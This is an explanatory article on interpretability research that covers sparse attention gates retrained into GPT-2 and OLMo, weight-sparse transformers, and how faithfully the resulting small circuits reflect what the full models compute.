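During retraining, the loss includes a penalty equal to the expected number of open gates. Penalizing the softmax weights themselves would work less well, because many would stay small but above zero, and information could still pass through them. Each gate is either open or closed, so Draye and colleagues compute the output with the sampled gate and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it.

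They also set a limit $\tau$ on the model's loss in predicting the next token, written CE. Retraining solves

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[\sum_{l} \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}|A_l|$ for the expected number of open gates in layer $l$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the loss is above the limit, which makes accurate prediction count for more. When the loss drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the penalty on open gates counts for relatively more. Links keep closing for as long as the model can afford to lose them. When OLMo's loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close links eased automatically and the model recovered.

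An extra term in the loss rewards the retrained model for giving the same output probabilities as the original. Draye and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's parameters, but for OLMo they trained only small matrices added to the existing ones. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single GPU.

### The links that stay open

After retraining, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links on 64-token texts, and OLMo kept 0.44% on 512-token texts. Draye and colleagues set limits on the loss that allowed perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. The retrained OLMo scored close to the original on the benchmarks they tried.

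The heads in the retrained GPT-2 have an average of 0.14 links per query, so an average head has no links for at least 86% of queries. But the model has 144 heads, so a position still receives about 20 links on average across all of them.

Retraining mostly removed attention sinks. In the original GPT-2, the share of attention going to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the retrained version, it drops sharply after the third layer and is close to zero from the sixth layer onwards. This fits the explanation that sinks let a head do nothing, since a head in the retrained version can do nothing by closing its gates instead.

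Draye and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of links open, the model found a fact hidden in a long text in 91.9% of cases, against 91.8% for a version with full attention. In a similar test with a hidden passkey, the figures were 92.2% and 92.5%. At 8,192 tokens, however, 0.4% can mean 33 links per query in each head, far more for a reader to trace than in GPT-2.

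### Smaller circuits

To find the circuit for a task, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts, one that the model completes correctly and one altered so that it does not. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on the altered prompt and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They ranked the heads by this drop, then did the same for single attention links. Finally, they kept only the top-ranked heads or links, froze everything else, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the preference.

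On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the retrained one needed 9. Most of those 9 clearly showed the pattern of induction heads. The other tasks included choosing the right name in a sentence about two people, completing a year with a later one and, for OLMo, filling in the documentation of a computer function. Across these tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

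The circuits have fewer links partly because retraining left fewer links in the whole model. It cut the total by a factor of about 450 in GPT-2 and 230 in OLMo, a larger reduction than in the circuits themselves. The reduction in heads is smaller but more informative, because the penalty counts links and does not directly limit how many heads a task uses.

A second analysis, on GPT-2 alone, followed the influence of one feature on another, much as Kamath and colleagues did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Accounting for 90% of the influence took on average 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model. The analysis took minutes per prompt instead of hours because the researchers could skip closed links, which have no effect.

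### What open and closed gates leave out

A closed gate is a stronger guarantee than a small attention weight, because the value vector at that position contributes nothing to that head's output for that query. But the position still takes part in softmax, so it can change the weights on other positions, and a list of open links doesn't show this influence. If a different third word in the example raised the lowered dot product from −4 to −2, that word's gate would still be closed 88% of the time, but the weight on "dull" would fall from 0.844 to 0.787.

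An attention link that remains after retraining shows that information passed between two positions, but not what that information was. Draye and colleagues asked GPT-2 to complete the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*, and traced 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small" to five heads in the retrained model, against more than forty in the original. All five attended from the last position to "large". A heat map of these heads would colour "large" and leave "opposite" blank, although the answer depends on both. The researchers examined why the heads attended there and found that the keys at "large" also responded to features for "opposite". Earlier layers had already carried information about "opposite" to that position.

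Retraining does not prevent this mixing. The penalty counts the links in each layer separately, so even a sparse model can contain many routes through several layers. If GPT-2's open links were spread evenly, each position would receive about 0.86 links per layer from all heads together, not counting positions that masking rules out. The residual connection adds one more route per layer, so over 12 layers there would be $1.86^{12}$, or about 1,700, routes into each final hidden state. The feed-forward networks between the attention layers also stay as dense as before. Meister and colleagues found in small classifiers that a few important hidden states need not correspond to a few important words, and this method does not rule that out in larger models.

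### An earlier model that counts whole routes

The gates come from Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, who built a transformer to predict how objects in a scene will move. All three are also authors of the later paper. Their penalty covers routes through the whole network. If $A^l$ records the open links in layer $l$ of $L$ layers and $I$ is the identity matrix, the number of routes between each pair of objects is

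$$\bar{A} = (A^{L} + I)\cdots(A^{2} + I)(A^{1} + I).$$

An entry of zero means that one object cannot influence the prediction for another, even indirectly. A penalty that favors zeros would be much harder to satisfy in a language model, because almost every word has some effect on later ones.

In two of their settings, both simulations, Lei and colleagues knew the true causes and could count the missing and false links in the model's map. In a version of Pong, the map averaged 1.5 errors with gates and 6.4 with ordinary attention. In a physics simulation with balls, walls and cannons, it averaged 1.2 and 6.3 respectively. To turn the ordinary weights into a map, they used the cut-off that gave the fewest errors, which nobody could choose without knowing the true causes. Predictions were slightly better with gates in both simulations.

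A model with ordinary attention can predict well while still giving some weight to irrelevant objects, as in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's image tasks. But with the penalty, every unnecessary link increases the training loss.

The simulations are better evidence for sparse attention than circuit size is, because the links were compared with a known answer. However, the simulations had two advantages that the language models lack. They supplied a separate vector for each object, and their penalty counted indirect routes.

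### Whether the retrained model explains the original

Draye and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 with the retrained version. On two of the tasks, the two models shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads. They also compared the open links in each retrained head with the largest attention weights in the corresponding original head. Only 5% to 10% matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads.

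Retraining therefore does more than remove the original model's unimportant links. Draye and colleagues describe the differences as an expected result of their method, which did not aim to preserve the original circuits. They consider those circuits too spread out to interpret. But the measurements are evidence against assuming that models with similar predictions compute them in the same way. If a company uses the original GPT-2, an auditor can treat the retrained version's circuits as, at most, a source of hypotheses about it. The company could avoid this problem by using the retrained version instead, which has a slightly higher loss.

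*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) gives another reason for caution. A model that is still training can adapt to whatever links its gates favour, so an open gate may partly reflect this adaptation. In a transformer with 31 million parameters, gates trained together with the rest of the model gave a perplexity of 48.7, hardly better than the 49.8 from fixed random gates. When the model's own parameters were frozen, learned gates reached 37.3 and random ones 46.9. In Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model, the advantage of learned gates over random ones shrank from 31.6 to 6.9 points of perplexity as the number of trainable layers rose from none to 8 of 28.

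The comparison with GPT-2 and OLMo is indirect because Aquino-Michaels used separate gate parameters and did not hold the loss near its original level. The jointly trained models also performed far worse than the same model with full attention, which had a perplexity of 37.3. Random gates could hardly have kept GPT-2 within 2% of its original perplexity with 0.22% of its links. Still, a control with random gates would show how much of the final pattern comes from the original model.

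Draye and colleagues recommend their method as a way to make models easier to audit, but add that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

### Sparse parameters instead of sparse attention

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a different method to get simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher can trace its inputs and outputs.

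For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task while every other one was fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

One circuit determines whether the model closes a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Attention gates alone don't explain why the head attends to the opening mark, which depends on the key, or what it copies from there, which depends on the value.

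A second circuit works out how deeply a list is nested. One of its heads gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token, and so averages a signal for opening brackets. On a heat map, this head would appear to do nothing in particular. Gao and colleagues inferred from the circuit that long lists should dilute the average and cause errors. The complete model did make these errors, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Successful predictions like this are strong evidence that a circuit describes something real.

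They also tried to explain an existing, ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's hidden states into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The results are preliminary, but these experiments test the link between the two models directly, which comparing their predictions would not do.

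The main obstacle is that sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had also not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

### Circuits that do the task in a different way

A researcher who repeated the experiments in 2026, on simple stories instead of code, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that the circuits look interpretable. The same researcher then found several signs that the circuits may not show what the full model does:

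- The search also succeeded on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 parts was over 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the circuit for the pronoun task, the same head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the only values it had kept were ones that respond to names.
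- Some parts changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.
- In another task, the pronoun had to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by avoiding the gender of the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on those sentences.

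The second finding is the most relevant to attention because the circuit did the task without the attention pattern that the full model used. Even a small, readable circuit can therefore be misleading about where the full model attends.

Gao and colleagues had conceded in their paper that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activity with activity from other texts instead of with its average. They argued that freezing parts of a model in an unnatural state should harm performance far more often than help it. That may be true of parts chosen at random, but the search selects the rare choices that help, and the nonsense task shows that it can find them. Another researcher made a similar point in reply to the replication, noting that in a large network one can choose parts to remove whose effects cancel so as to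 produce the right answer. The researcher proposed removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the parts outside the circuit, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient choice.

The replication's author acknowledged that the criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training itself. The criticism may also overstate the problem for the original circuits, because the replication mostly froze parts at zero. This usually gave much smaller circuits than freezing them at their average, and the author later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful.

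Draye and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they ranked heads by their individual effects rather than searching for the best combination. But they too tried both zeros and averages, and for each model they reported whichever gave the smaller circuits.

### Tests still missing, and larger models

In the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Draye, treat both kinds of sparse training as ways to make models easier to analyse. They write that such methods do not yet make a model's computation completely or immediately understandable. They call a circuit faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, and estimate that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

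Draye and colleagues' count of heads and links mainly tests sufficiency. Barez and colleagues also ask whether a finding holds when the random seed changes. The results for GPT-2 and OLMo come from one retrained version of each model, so a second run might keep different links and still predict equally well.

Other evidence suggests that sparsity makes a model's individual parameters easier to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when each parameter matters, then tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% of the non-zero parameters they sampled from a sparse model by Gao and colleagues and 9.6% of those from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The test covered only feed-forward layers.

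Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and limited each feed-forward layer to 8 active neurons out of 8,192. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the predicted word's probability. Simplifying a model's parts does not guarantee that the whole model becomes simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its parameters more modular but did not make its computation more modular.

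Sparse attention itself works at a much larger scale. Throughout training on 3 trillion tokens in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a model with sparse attention had almost the same loss as one with full attention. *SAS* (2026) describes a way to add sparse attention to trained models by optimising the prediction loss directly. Both methods are meant to make processing long texts more efficient, and a low loss does not show whether the selected links explain an output.

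Tracing what passes along the links remains difficult in larger models. Draye and colleagues followed features only in GPT-2, because training the extra networks that identify features would have taken too many resources for OLMo-7B. Work by Arora, Wu and colleagues may offer a way around this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that the neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features those networks learn, and they used the neurons to trace circuits without retraining the model.
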